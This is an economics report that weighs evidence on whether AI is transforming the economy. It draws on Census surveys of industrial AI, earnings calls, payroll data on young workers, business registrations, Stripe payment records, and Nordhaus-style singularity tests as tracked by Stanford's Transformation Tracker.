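The US Census Bureau asked manufacturers about AI in surveys covering 2017 and 2021. McElheran, Yang and colleagues helped design the questions and linked the answers to records of output, staff and equipment. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far of whether individual firms follow the productivity J-curve. According to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 survey covered about 28,500 plants, and only 22.8% of US plants used any AI. Typical uses included spotting defects in product images and predicting when machines would need maintenance.

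The economists combined the answers into an index of AI use and estimated its relation to productivity in several ways.

| Method | Data | Change in TFP for one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of plants, adjusted for management, skills and other technology | 2021 | −1.3% |
| Each firm compared with its own past | 2012 to 2017 | about −2% |
| Instrumental variable | 2021 | −44% |

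The first two estimates are similar, and the third is more than twenty times as large. The first two probably understate the loss if better firms adopt first or managers report their AI use inaccurately.

Its instrument was whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a reason for delaying or avoiding AI. Plants where the manager did not name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their value added was about 6% lower than at otherwise similar plants with as many workers. In logarithms, the calculation for labour productivity is

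−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

which is a fall of 54%. Taking account of equipment gives the 44% fall in TFP. The instrument therefore moved AI use by about a twelfth of a standard deviation, and the calculation scaled the result up twelvefold. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 13% to a loss of 65%.

McElheran and colleagues think the 44% figure applies to plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the skills, about 3% of the sample, and do not regard it as typical. Those plants were much less likely than average to keep digital records. Even so, the same method gives a loss of about $11 million in yearly profit per plant, as much as the average plant earned.

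The instrument may also be flawed. Only 12% of managers named a lack of expertise, and those who did had presumably thought seriously about using AI. Such managers may run better plants, in which case the other plants would be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI. The economists tested for a similar problem in workshops that make small custom orders and in single-plant firms, where the instrument had no detectable relation to AI use. If the instrument affected productivity only through AI, the 6% gap should disappear in these groups. It shrank to about 2% and 1%, but the margins of error were roughly 6 points either way, so the gap could still be as large as the original.

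An early abstract of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a Census Bureau working paper, claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve. By December 2025 the economists were presenting the instrumental-variable results more cautiously, as part of a "collage of evidence". That caution seems right. All three methods point to an early loss, but a loss of 1 to 2% is more believable than one of 44%.

Some of the loss came from real disruption, in addition to the unmeasured investment that the original J-curve theory describes. The instrumented estimates suggest that plants with more AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. At plants more than 25 years old, managers also dropped practices that had worked well, such as reviewing production targets with frontline staff. The economists calculate that dropping them could explain about half of the loss at those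 plants.

The evidence for a recovery is weaker. Among firms that survived until 2021, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment over four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in labour productivity. A gain of 0.3% would recover less than a fifth of the initial loss of about 2%, although the two figures measure productivity somewhat differently. The comparison also excludes firms that failed, so the true recovery may have been even smaller. McElheran and colleagues say they cannot identify when the returns turned positive.

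The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that AI use was associated with higher productivity from the start at firms less than about 13 years old, and with lower productivity at older ones. An average over all firms can therefore hide the companies already benefiting from AI, which may be the best place to look for early signs of transformative AI.

### Earnings calls before and after ChatGPT

Rice (Central Bank of Ireland) and Guerrini (European Central Bank) presented their study at a Bank of Finland conference in June 2026. It uses 340,361 earnings calls from 2010 through 2025, in which executives of listed companies discussed results with investors.

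A keyword search picked out sentences about AI, and a language model then classified each one by whether it showed that the company was using or investing in AI. For example, a statement that a freight company had deployed AI to plan its routes counted, but a remark that AI was on everyone's mind did not. The model's classifications matched human judgements on 87% of 500 test sentences. A company counted as an adopter once its calls had shown AI use in two quarters in a row.

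Rice and Guerrini paired 1,296 AI adopters with companies that never adopted AI but were in the same broad sector and had similar size, margins, debt and past growth. Before adoption, employment had grown at nearly the same rate in both groups. The table shows how much faster or slower the adopters grew than their matches in the three years after adoption, with 95% margins of error.

| Yearly growth compared with matched companies | Before late 2022 | From late 2022 |
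|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points (± 0.8) | −0.7 points (± 0.6) |
| Revenue | −1.8 points (± 1.4) | +0.7 points (± 1.6) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points (± 1.3) | +1.6 points (± 1.7) |

Rice and Guerrini compare the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT. They interpret the earlier period as the investment phase of a J-curve. In the later period, they see AI starting to replace labour, and they see the first signs of higher productivity.

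The evidence that revenue per employee fell before late 2022 is moderately strong, since the margin of error only just excludes zero. The evidence that it rose afterward is weaker, and the rise could be due to chance. The estimated trends for the two periods differ by about 3 points a year, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points if the estimates are independent, so the trend probably did change.

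The employment estimates alone cannot show that AI began to affect hiring in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The slowdown in hiring is statistically significant only in the second period, but the estimates for the two periods differ by less than half a point, with a margin of error of about 1 point on that difference. A March draft of the paper, which sorted companies by when they adopted AI, found a larger difference. Employment growth slowed by 1.7 points a year at companies that adopted during the generative AI wave, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points at earlier adopters.

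The J-curve also doesn't fully explain the results. In the second period, the estimates for the first months after adoption come entirely from companies that adopted AI after ChatGPT's release, and those companies should have been in the dip if every adopter went through a J-curve. Newer AI may require less rebuilding, the later adopters may be different kinds of companies, or the gain may have another cause. Interest rates rose and technology firms cut costs in the same period, and Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that leaving out US technology firms only partly controls for these changes.

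The average result for revenue per employee is also fragile. In the March draft, revenue per employee grew 1.6 percentage points a year faster after sustained adoption. In the June version, which used a revised matching method, it grew 0.2 points slower. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, but an indicator whose sign depends on how economists choose the comparison companies is a poor early warning.

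### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known payroll study, compares occupations instead of firms. It uses records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. ADP removes the employers' names, so the economists cannot tell which firms use AI. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

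Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with what it would have been with the same growth, employment in the exposed jobs was therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

lower. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Companies mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them.

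Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One rival explanation was that interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT's release, had hurt the same occupations. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Economists using online professional profiles found that the relation with AI largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the payroll data and got the opposite result.

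Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and accounting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces the gap to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI has its effect, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. That is plausible, but it means the data cannot separate the effect of AI from that of something else that hurt recent graduates.

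The exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, and their decline began before ChatGPT's release. By November 2022 they were back to about where they had been before the boom, so the pandemic explains the first 13 points of the 30-point decline but not the 17 that followed.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health care and public administration.

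The estimate that comes closest to a study of firms has weakened. It compares young workers at the same employer who are more and less exposed to AI, which controls for anything that affects the whole company. In August 2025, it showed a decline of about 11% for the most exposed fifth of occupations. With newer data, better occupation codes and the same rules for choosing firms, the decline is about 5%, which could be due to chance. The decline for the next fifth is still about 12%.

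The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use the Claude models to do tasks for them, and do not follow the same pattern where people use them mainly for help. They are also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Both findings support AI as a cause. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive and say that no single study should count as definitive. The gap is well established for this group of employers, but how much of it AI caused is still unknown.

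### Conflicting results

Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI grew faster than other firms, while Rice and Guerrini found that, before late 2022, the revenue of firms that adopted AI grew more slowly. Both studies covered listed companies over overlapping periods, so the arrival of generative AI cannot explain why their results differ.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results may come from which companies they included. The revenue loss in the earnings-call study is largest among US technology firms, which Babina and colleagues left out of their main analysis. They also gave more weight to companies with more résumés, so very large employers dominate their results. A company that builds a team of AI specialists over several years has also probably done more with AI than one that mentions it on two successive calls.

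European evidence is more favourable. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. The gain came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software for each worker. TFP excludes gains from extra capital, so labour productivity can rise in this way even if TFP falls, as it did in American factories. The benefits were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and depended on investment in software, data and training.

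In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces to government records. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on productivity or jobs. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with the American payroll data, but a large change for young people in some occupations can be too small to detect in an average over all ages.

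The findings on timing are more consistent. Sales took two to three years to respond to AI in the 2010s, and American factories had recovered only a little four years after their survey. Only the earnings-call study has any evidence that the delay has shortened since 2022, and that evidence is weak.

### From data to publication

| Study | Latest survey or data | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
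| Babina and colleagues | 2018 | November 2023 | about five years |
| McElheran and colleagues | 2021 | 2025 | about four years |
| Rice and Guerrini | December 2025 | March 2026 | about three months |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | August 2026 | about six weeks |

The longer delays come partly from peer review and from the checks that protect confidential government data. Babina and colleagues had submitted their paper to the journal by May 2022. McElheran and colleagues were still presenting results from the 2017 and 2021 surveys in July 2026, when the AI those surveys covered was at least one generation out of date.

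Even the faster studies describe an earlier period than their publication dates suggest. Rice and Guerrini's second period runs from late 2022 to the end of 2025, so its midpoint was two years old when they presented it. They also measure growth over the previous twelve months, which means a sudden change takes a year to show up in full. None of the firm studies covers 2026.

The payroll figures come closest to a live warning system. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates them every month, on the theory that some groups of workers can be a leading indicator for the rest. But frequent updates do not guarantee quick answers, and the question about education was still open a year after the first version of the study appeared.

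Comparing adopters with other companies also works worst during the kind of transformation that an early-warning system is meant to detect. If nearly every company adopted AI and gained equally, the measured difference between adopters and the rest would be zero, and the study would miss the transformation. If adopters instead took customers from the comparison companies, as may have happened with computers, the study would exaggerate the gain. An adopter that won $5 million of sales from an equally large rival would end up $10 million ahead, although total sales had not changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms may change their behavior in anticipation of AI. If a company stops hiring a year before its AI system is ready, its slow employment growth will seem to predate any effect of AI.

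So far, these studies have been useful mainly for confirming changes after they happen. They are much better than company accounts or executives' opinions for determining whether AI caused a change, but most of that advantage comes from waiting. Waiting is necessary partly because the effects are small. The earnings-call study has a margin of error of 1.7 points, so it cannot confirm a gain of 1 point a year in revenue per employee.

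A transformation would be much easier to detect. If adopters' revenue per employee started growing 10 percentage points a year faster than that of similar companies, the difference would stand out even if a single year of data had three times the margin of error. Now that a language model can read the earnings calls, economists could repeat the study every quarter using the same matching rules. That would probably give a usable signal within about a year of an abrupt change, as long as enough companies without AI remained for comparison.

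## Business records and cases: speed of entry into new markets

Most of the statistical studies follow companies that existed before they adopted AI. If AI made it much easier to start a business, or to move an existing one into an unfamiliar trade, some of the earliest signs would come from companies too young to appear in those studies. Such companies show up in business registrations and payment records within weeks.

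### How to measure entry

Suppose the translation agency from the first section decides in January to offer bookkeeping and makes its first sale in March. Its entry took two months. By December it has sold $9 million of translation, $0.8 million of bookkeeping and $0.2 million of web design. Saying that it sells in three industries exaggerates how far it has moved, so a better count gives small sidelines less weight:

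effective number of industries = 1 / (sum of the squares of each industry's share of sales)

For the agency, this is 1 / (0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02²), or about 1.2. Another measure is the share of revenue from recent products, which is 10% for the agency if both sidelines are new. The manufacturer 3M has long tracked a version of this figure that counts products introduced in the previous five years.

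Outsiders can seldom calculate any of these measures. Companies rarely say when they decided to enter a market, and listed companies have a lot of freedom in how they divide their revenue into segments. At AI developers, the share of revenue from recent products is a poor measure of entry into new markets, because they replace their models so often that most sales come from new ones even if the customers and uses stay the same.

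Most of the evidence is about start-ups because their speed of entry is easier to measure than that of established companies. A start-up's date of incorporation can stand in for the date it decided to enter the market, and payment companies record its first sale. However, an established company succeeding in several unrelated industries would be more informative.

### Why AI might favour newcomers

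The network model of Chatterji and colleagues implies that firms with long chains of production steps have the most to rebuild around AI, which gives newcomers an opening. Suppose an AI-based process would save an insurance broker $2 million a year and cost $3 million to build. An established broker would also lose $4 million of business while its best people designed the process. Over three years it would save $6 million but spend or lose $7 million, so it keeps the old process. A newcomer, with no existing business to neglect, would come out $3 million ahead, minus whatever it spent on winning customers. But once the newcomer appears, the established broker could lose customers by keeping the old process, so rebuilding may become worthwhile.

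Entry might also speed up suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can complete several neighbouring steps as one chain. In this model, productivity does not rise in proportion to the quality of AI. For example, if AI can do steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 of a job, a person still has to do step 3. A small improvement that lets AI do step 3 removes both the handover to that person and the handover back.

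Chatterji and colleagues also give reasons why large firms might win instead. Fully using transformative AI may take a lot of computing power and close relationships with the developers of leading models, both of which large companies can get more easily. If a few suppliers control the best AI, they can raise prices and cut into the profits of firms that build on it. A newcomer's lead may be short, since rivals could copy anything that one founder can build with cheap AI. A count of new entrants could therefore miss a transformation led by large companies, or give a false alarm based on newcomers whose sales soon disappear.

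### Business registrations

Americans filed 5.6 million applications to start a business in 2025. Applications have risen 24% since ChatGPT's release, most strongly in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to a research note by the trading firm Citadel Securities described in PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026).

A business application is only a request for a federal tax number, and few applicants go on to hire anyone. The Census Bureau projects how many will have a payroll within four quarters. The February figures below come from the Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), the September figures from its *Business Formation Statistics* (2026), and the October figures from Nordqvist's *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (2026).

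| Month in 2026 | Applications | Projected to hire within four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 496,443 | 28,994 | 5.8% |
| September | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |
| October | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

The number of new employers has grown slowly for a long time. It was 22,694 in July 2004, before seasonal adjustment, according to *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, a table in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. October's figure is 23% higher, and the US population grew by about 17% in the same period.

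Applicants have also become less likely to plan on hiring. Between February and June, total applications rose by 7%, while those that gave a date for first paying wages fell by 7%, to 35,695 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026*, 2026). *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) describes a similar split over a longer period. Total applications began to climb faster in late 2024, but the ones most likely to lead to hiring stayed fairly stable.

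Tedeschi and colleagues, who write for the payments company Stripe, think AI is filling gaps that founders once had to hire for. They argue against fraud as an explanation because the federal loan programme that gave people a reason to register businesses they never meant to run in 2020 has no equivalent now. Registrations have also risen since 2017 by about 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France. Part of that rise came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it. People registering side jobs would also produce the American pattern of more applications and less hiring.

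The Census Bureau's projections of hiring by new businesses are badly suited to detecting whether founders are using AI agents in place of employees. The Bureau uses a statistical model to estimate each applicant's chance of hiring, and its latest counts of applicants who actually hired are for people who applied in December 2022, one month after ChatGPT's release. If founders who would once have hired five people now use AI agents instead, a model fitted to earlier applicants will keep predicting that they hire. On the current schedule, the actual count for October 2026 applicants will come out in about early 2030.

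Monthly totals are more timely but erratic. Total applications fell in February 2026 because retail applications fell by 30%, even though applications in all other industries combined rose slightly.

### Time to the first sale

Stripe also runs Atlas, a service that helps founders incorporate. Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* reports that 20% of Atlas start-ups charged a customer within 30 days of incorporation in 2025, up from 8% in 2020. Among those that took a payment within three months, the median time to first payment fell from 38 days in 2024 to 34 in 2025.

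This is partly because, from January 2025, Atlas let founders accept payments before they had a tax number, which saved some founders outside the United States up to five months. The change would not directly explain why the median start-up's revenue in its first six months rose by 39%.

Carey also reports that 56% more start-ups reached $100,000 of revenue in their first six months than in 2024, and did so in 108 days instead of 121. But Stripe's chief executive, Collison (2025), reports in *Atlas Year* that Atlas incorporations also grew, by 36%, so the share of start-ups reaching $100,000 rose by only about 15%. Collison guesses that AI and stablecoins (digital currencies tied to ordinary ones) have opened up new possibilities, but is not sure how to explain the faster revenue.

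Results for solo founders are much less encouraging. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that their median revenue over the first six months fell by 23% in 2025, while revenue for the top tenth rose by 19%. The top tenth earned 61 times as much as the median, up from about 34 times four years earlier. Solo founders made up 63% of new Atlas corporations in the second quarter of 2026. A 23% fall in the median for such a large group is hard to reconcile with a 39% rise for all start-ups, unless start-ups with several founders did extremely well or the two articles used different methods.

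A first sale is also weak evidence of a lasting business. Among solo founders with mid-range revenue, only 8% of first-month customers came back the following month, compared with nearly 30% for founders in the top tenth.

Businesses have also reached larger milestones sooner. Tedeschi and colleagues found that businesses that joined Stripe in 2025 were about 30% more likely to reach $1 million of total revenue within a year than those that joined in 2023, and roughly three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. This is better evidence than the solo founders' results because it covers every kind of business on the platform, but the mix of businesses that choose Stripe may have changed over those six years.

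Stripe has a commercial interest in these numbers. In August 2026 it told investors that 1 January had marked the "beginning of the singularity", meaning a major turning point in long-term trends (Primack and Lawler, 2026, *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*). The share of its revenue from AI and crypto companies had more than doubled in a year. The payment records are probably accurate, but Stripe chooses which ones to publish.

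### Very small companies with large sales

Sam Altman of OpenAI has speculated that AI could soon make possible a one-person company worth $1 billion. The Peak, a business newsletter, reports that the number of people on Stripe earning more than $1 million a year by themselves more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. But Tedeschi and colleagues say that Stripe cannot tell from a sign-up whether a business has employees. In Carey's figures, "solo" means only that the company has one founder, who could have twenty employees.

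Official counts can also change because the rules for classifying businesses change. Until 2022, the Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and reclassified those whose owners reported none. When the bureau raised the revenue limits, its count of high-revenue businesses without employees rose sharply.

The individual cases below give more detail. Their headcounts and the sales of Mojang and Medvi come from press reports. Lovable's revenue comes from Stripe's talk *Inside the AI economy* (2026).

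| Company | Yearly sales | Employees | Sales per employee | Some of the outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mojang, maker of the game Minecraft, 2013 | about $330 million | about 40 | $8 million | a studio that made versions for games consoles |
| Lovable, which builds apps from written requests, early 2026 | $400 million, annualized | about 146 | $2.7 million | AI models from other developers |
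| Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs, 2025 | about $400 million | 2 | $200 million | doctors, pharmacies and delivery firms |

Mojang reached its figure without modern AI. Lovable grew much faster, reaching $100 million in annualized revenue in eight months and $400 million eight months later, but it kept hiring.

Medvi resembles the company Altman had in mind only if one leaves out the people who work for its suppliers. Its founder used AI for much of the software and advertising, while other firms provided the medical care and the drugs. Suppose half of Medvi's sales went to suppliers that employ one person for every $300,000 they receive. Those sales would then require nearly 670 workers, and revenue per worker would be about $600,000. AI may well have helped two people enter a medical market quickly, but people still did most of the work.

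### AI developers in their customers' markets

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons for Cowork, its assistant for office work, including one that reviewed contracts and others for finance, sales and marketing. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by about 16%. RELX, which owns the rival LexisNexis, fell by about 14%, and the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer by about 13%.

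By early February software companies had lost nearly $1 trillion in market value, and the loss may have reached $2 trillion in the following weeks (Tedeschi, 2026, *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS*). Later that month OpenAI launched Frontier, a service for running AI agents inside companies, and Anthropic added tools for investment banking and wealth management. Thomson Reuters' shares rose about 11% in a day when Anthropic presented the company as a partner on 24 February.

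These share prices moved in response to announcements because there were hardly any sales. Anthropic included the legal add-on in subscriptions that customers already paid for, so the add-on had no revenue of its own. It was a tool for lawyers and competed with legal software, including some from companies that buy Anthropic's models, but Anthropic did not start selling legal advice to the lawyers' clients.

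Sales of other companies' software did not fall. Tedeschi used Stripe's payment records to build an index of about 72,000 software businesses that do not sell AI. Their combined revenue grew by 14% between May and December 2025, and by 21% over the same length of time from January 2026. The typical business did slow down during the sell-off, but the slowdown seems to have begun in late 2025. By September, the typical business was back on its earlier trend and software share prices had roughly recovered.

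An analyst who read the February crash as a sign that AI developers were already taking over these markets would so far have raised a false alarm. Investors were pricing in sales many years ahead, so they could still be right. The index also omits payments made outside Stripe, which probably include most of the large contracts that legal publishers depend on.

Programming tools are the clearest case of an AI developer entering a customer's market and earning a lot of money there. Anthropic put Claude Code on general sale in May 2025, in competition with Cursor, which runs partly on Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced $1 billion of annualized revenue from Claude Code six months later and more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, about 18% of the company's total at the time. The market was expanding so quickly that Cursor kept growing too. According to the Stripe talk, its sales reached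 $1 billion in under two years and $2 billion three months after that.

The payment data lend some support to both sides of Chatterji and colleagues' argument. Software businesses less than a year old grew especially fast in early 2026, and since April they have been more likely than older ones to use Stripe's tools for AI agents. Among companies that sell AI, however, size seems to help. Tedeschi (2026) reports in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* that these companies' combined revenue rose by 103% in the year to 8 November, while the median business's revenue rose by 41%. The equivalent figures for other software were 33% and 15%.

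### Other reasons for fast entry

Cheap capital lets a company pay to acquire customers before it has a good product. This does not seem to explain the Atlas results, because the share of start-ups that raised money within three months of incorporating fell from 3.1% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025. Contrary Research reports that Midjourney reached $500 million of annualized revenue in under three years without outside investment. But many AI start-ups sell to other start-ups, so some of their revenue can still come from investors' money, as it did during the dot-com boom.

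Acquisitions can put a company into a new market in a day. In August 2026 Stripe confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many AI models. Primack and Lawler report a price of more than $8 billion. Once Stripe's accounts include OpenRouter's sales, its share of revenue from recent products will rise, although Stripe did not develop the service.

Some companies already have an audience or a way to reach one. The app builder Rork made $100,000 in five days after one of its posts on X went viral. Anthropic could offer Claude Code to developers who were already paying for its models. Selling the same software in more places also takes little new expertise. According to the Stripe talk, AI companies sold in 42 countries in their first year, compared with 25 for the fastest-growing software companies a few years earlier. This reflects wider distribution of one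 product, so it is weak evidence about entry into unfamiliar industries.

Many comparisons include only successful companies. In one often-quoted comparison, AI start-ups took a median of 11 months to reach $1 million of annual revenue, while earlier software start-ups took 15. According to Indie Hackers, a website for founders, the AI group was the 100 highest-earning private AI companies on Stripe in July 2024. If the number of start-ups doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 and their prospects stayed the same, the top 100 would be the best 0.5% instead of the best 1%, so their results would improve even though the typical start-up did no better. Even Tedeschi's medians leave out businesses in any week when they take no payments, so they exclude companies that have failed.

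### What would be harder to explain

Suppose a company with 50 employees starts selling bookkeeping, packaging design and freight insurance within a year. It makes no acquisitions, its combined number of staff and contractors grows by less than 10%, and its prices cover the full cost of the AI it uses. A year later, most of its customers in each industry renew. This would be hard to explain by capital, distribution or outsourcing, because each industry needs different expertise that the company has not hired or bought. Launching many products would be weaker evidence on its own, since Babina and colleagues found that companies that invested in the simpler AI of the 2010s also widened their product ranges.

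One such company could still be lucky. If one in ten attempts to enter an unrelated industry succeeds, and attempts are independent, a company that makes three attempts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding every time. Among 100,000 such companies, about 100 would do so without powerful AI, and journalists would write about those 100. The success rate over all attempts is much more informative. To measure it, researchers could choose a group of companies in advance, such as every company that applies for a trademark outside its own industry, and follow them all. A rise in the success rate from 10% to 30% in a couple of years, with no increase in hiring, would be a strong signal.

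Waiting for renewals would delay the warning by a year. Researchers could publish first sales immediately as a provisional figure, but the low return rates among solo founders' customers suggest that many of those sales would not lead to renewals.

No company described here fits the pattern. Anthropic comes closest in its range of markets, since it sells tools for programmers, lawyers and bankers. But these tools are mostly adaptations of the same models, and the company has hired heavily.

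## Checking the signals against the whole economy and past forecasts

A transformation that begins at a few companies must eventually show up in national figures. Those figures lag, but they can reveal a false alarm, because AI developers' sales cannot soar for many years without some measurable effect on the wider economy. Past forecasts provide another check, since some 2025 predictions about AI's abilities and revenue can already be compared with what happened.

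### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that information technology and AI were about to push the economy past a boundary beyond which growth keeps speeding up. A 2017 draft by Nordhaus calls the ease of replacing conventional inputs, such as labour, with information the key question. It matters because it determines who earns the extra income when computers improve:

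capital's income / labour's income = constant × (effective capital / labour)^(1 − 1/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by the productivity of each unit. A typical simulation, described in the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, sets σ at 1.25, so the exponent is 0.2. If capital starts with a third of all income and effective capital grows tenfold, its share rises to 44%. With σ at 0.8, the share would fall to 22%, because labour would become the scarce input.

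The simulation also holds labour constant and makes capital 10% more productive every year. In a simplified version that treats all capital as information capital and lets the amount of it grow as fast as output,

output growth = 10% × capital's share / (1 − capital's share)

Even though the rate of innovation stays constant, growth rises from 5% a year when capital earns a third of income to 10% when it earns half and 30% when it earns three quarters.

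Nordhaus derived six signs to look for, and Hanson counted four that the data contradicted. Productivity growth, for example, should have been rising but was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets this as not before 2100.

The tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at ruling out a future one. In the simplified model, capital's share takes about 15 years to rise from a third to 44%. The assumption of steady innovation also leaves out the feedback loop that worries people most, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before would depart from that assumption.

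### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a dashboard based on Nordhaus's work, first called the Takeoff Tracker and now the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains why the dashboard uses only three of the six signs.

| Nordhaus's sign | Used? | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | no | hard to estimate consistently and on time |
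| Productivity growth rises | yes | |
| Capital's share of income rises | yes | |
| Capital grows faster than output | no | could go either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of capital | yes | |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | no | no regularly updated estimates |

The lab thinks the ratio of capital to output might rise at first, as companies build data centres before the gains arrive, and fall later, when each machine produces more.

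Two of the tracker's twelve series follow capital's share through the supply chain. Suppose a company sells a server for $100 and spends $30 on wages and $50 on parts, leaving $20 for its owners. If the parts maker pays half of its income to capital, the server's total capital share is $20 plus $25, or 45% of the price. At 100%, machines would make machines with no human labour at any stage.

The tracker compares each series with simulated histories:

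1. The lab fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how long departures from the trend tend to last.
2. It uses this model to simulate many artificial histories, and fits the model again to each one, which allows for uncertainty about the trend.
3. From each refitted model it simulates values after 2019, on the assumption that the underlying level has stayed where it was in 2010.
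4. It compares the average of the latest year's real data with the same average in the simulations.

A value higher than 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. A value in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence. The latest result, from 1 July 2026, was as follows.

| Evidence | Series |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics, and its highest supply-chain share in any industry |
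| Mild (4) | ten-year real interest rate; growth in electricity generation; computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D |
| Strong (2) | capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports seven neutral series, three mild and two strong for May, a shift of one series from the earlier balance.

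If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the twelve series would still have a 20% chance of a mild or strong rating, so about 2.4 would get one. Six did, but the choice of 2010 explains much of the excess. Suppose a share was 40% that year and kept rising by half a point a year, as it had before, to reach 48% in 2026. If 95% of the simulated values are below 43%, the series counts as strong evidence even though its growth has not sped up. The lab chose this rule deliberately because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. Both of the strong series are continuing long upward trends, which is consistent with a slow approach to transformation but gives little indication of whether generative AI has changed anything.

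Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity, the three rates closest to the definition of transformative AI, remains within its usual range. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact and left out more speculative leading indicators, so the tracker is more useful for confirming a transformation than for warning of one early.

### How firms can surge while the economy looks ordinary

A company's effect on national growth depends on its size as well as its growth rate. Sales of $100 billion are about 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy. If they tripled every year while the rest of the economy didn't grow, they would pass 10% of the economy shortly after the third year. The last column of the table assumes that each extra dollar of sales adds only a third of a dollar to national output.

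| Time | Sales | Share of $30 trillion | Points added to growth that year, if all sales counted | If a third counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| After one year | $300 billion | 1% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| After two years | $900 billion | 3% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| After three years | $2.7 trillion | 9% | 6.0 | 2.0 |

An addition of 0.2 points to growth would be invisible, because ordinary revisions to the figures and unrelated changes from year to year are both larger, but an addition of two points would be hard to miss. On these assumptions, somebody watching company sales would see the surge about two years before it became obvious in the national accounts.

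But the first rows would look the same if sales levelled off at $900 billion, so they give an early warning only if we assume that sales will keep tripling.

One reason to count only part of the sales is that business customers use AI as an input. If an insurer with value added of $10 million buys $1 million of AI and neither sells more nor saves on anything else, its value added falls to $9 million. The AI developer and its suppliers gain $1 million of value added, so the total is still $10 million. National output rises only if the AI helps the insurer produce more or frees people and equipment to produce elsewhere.

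Adding up the sales of several AI companies also counts some money more than once. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a coding tool, whose maker pays $60 to a model developer, which pays $30 to a cloud provider. The three companies report $190 of sales, although the customer spent only $100. Leading developers sell worldwide, so their total sales are not a share of any one country's output.

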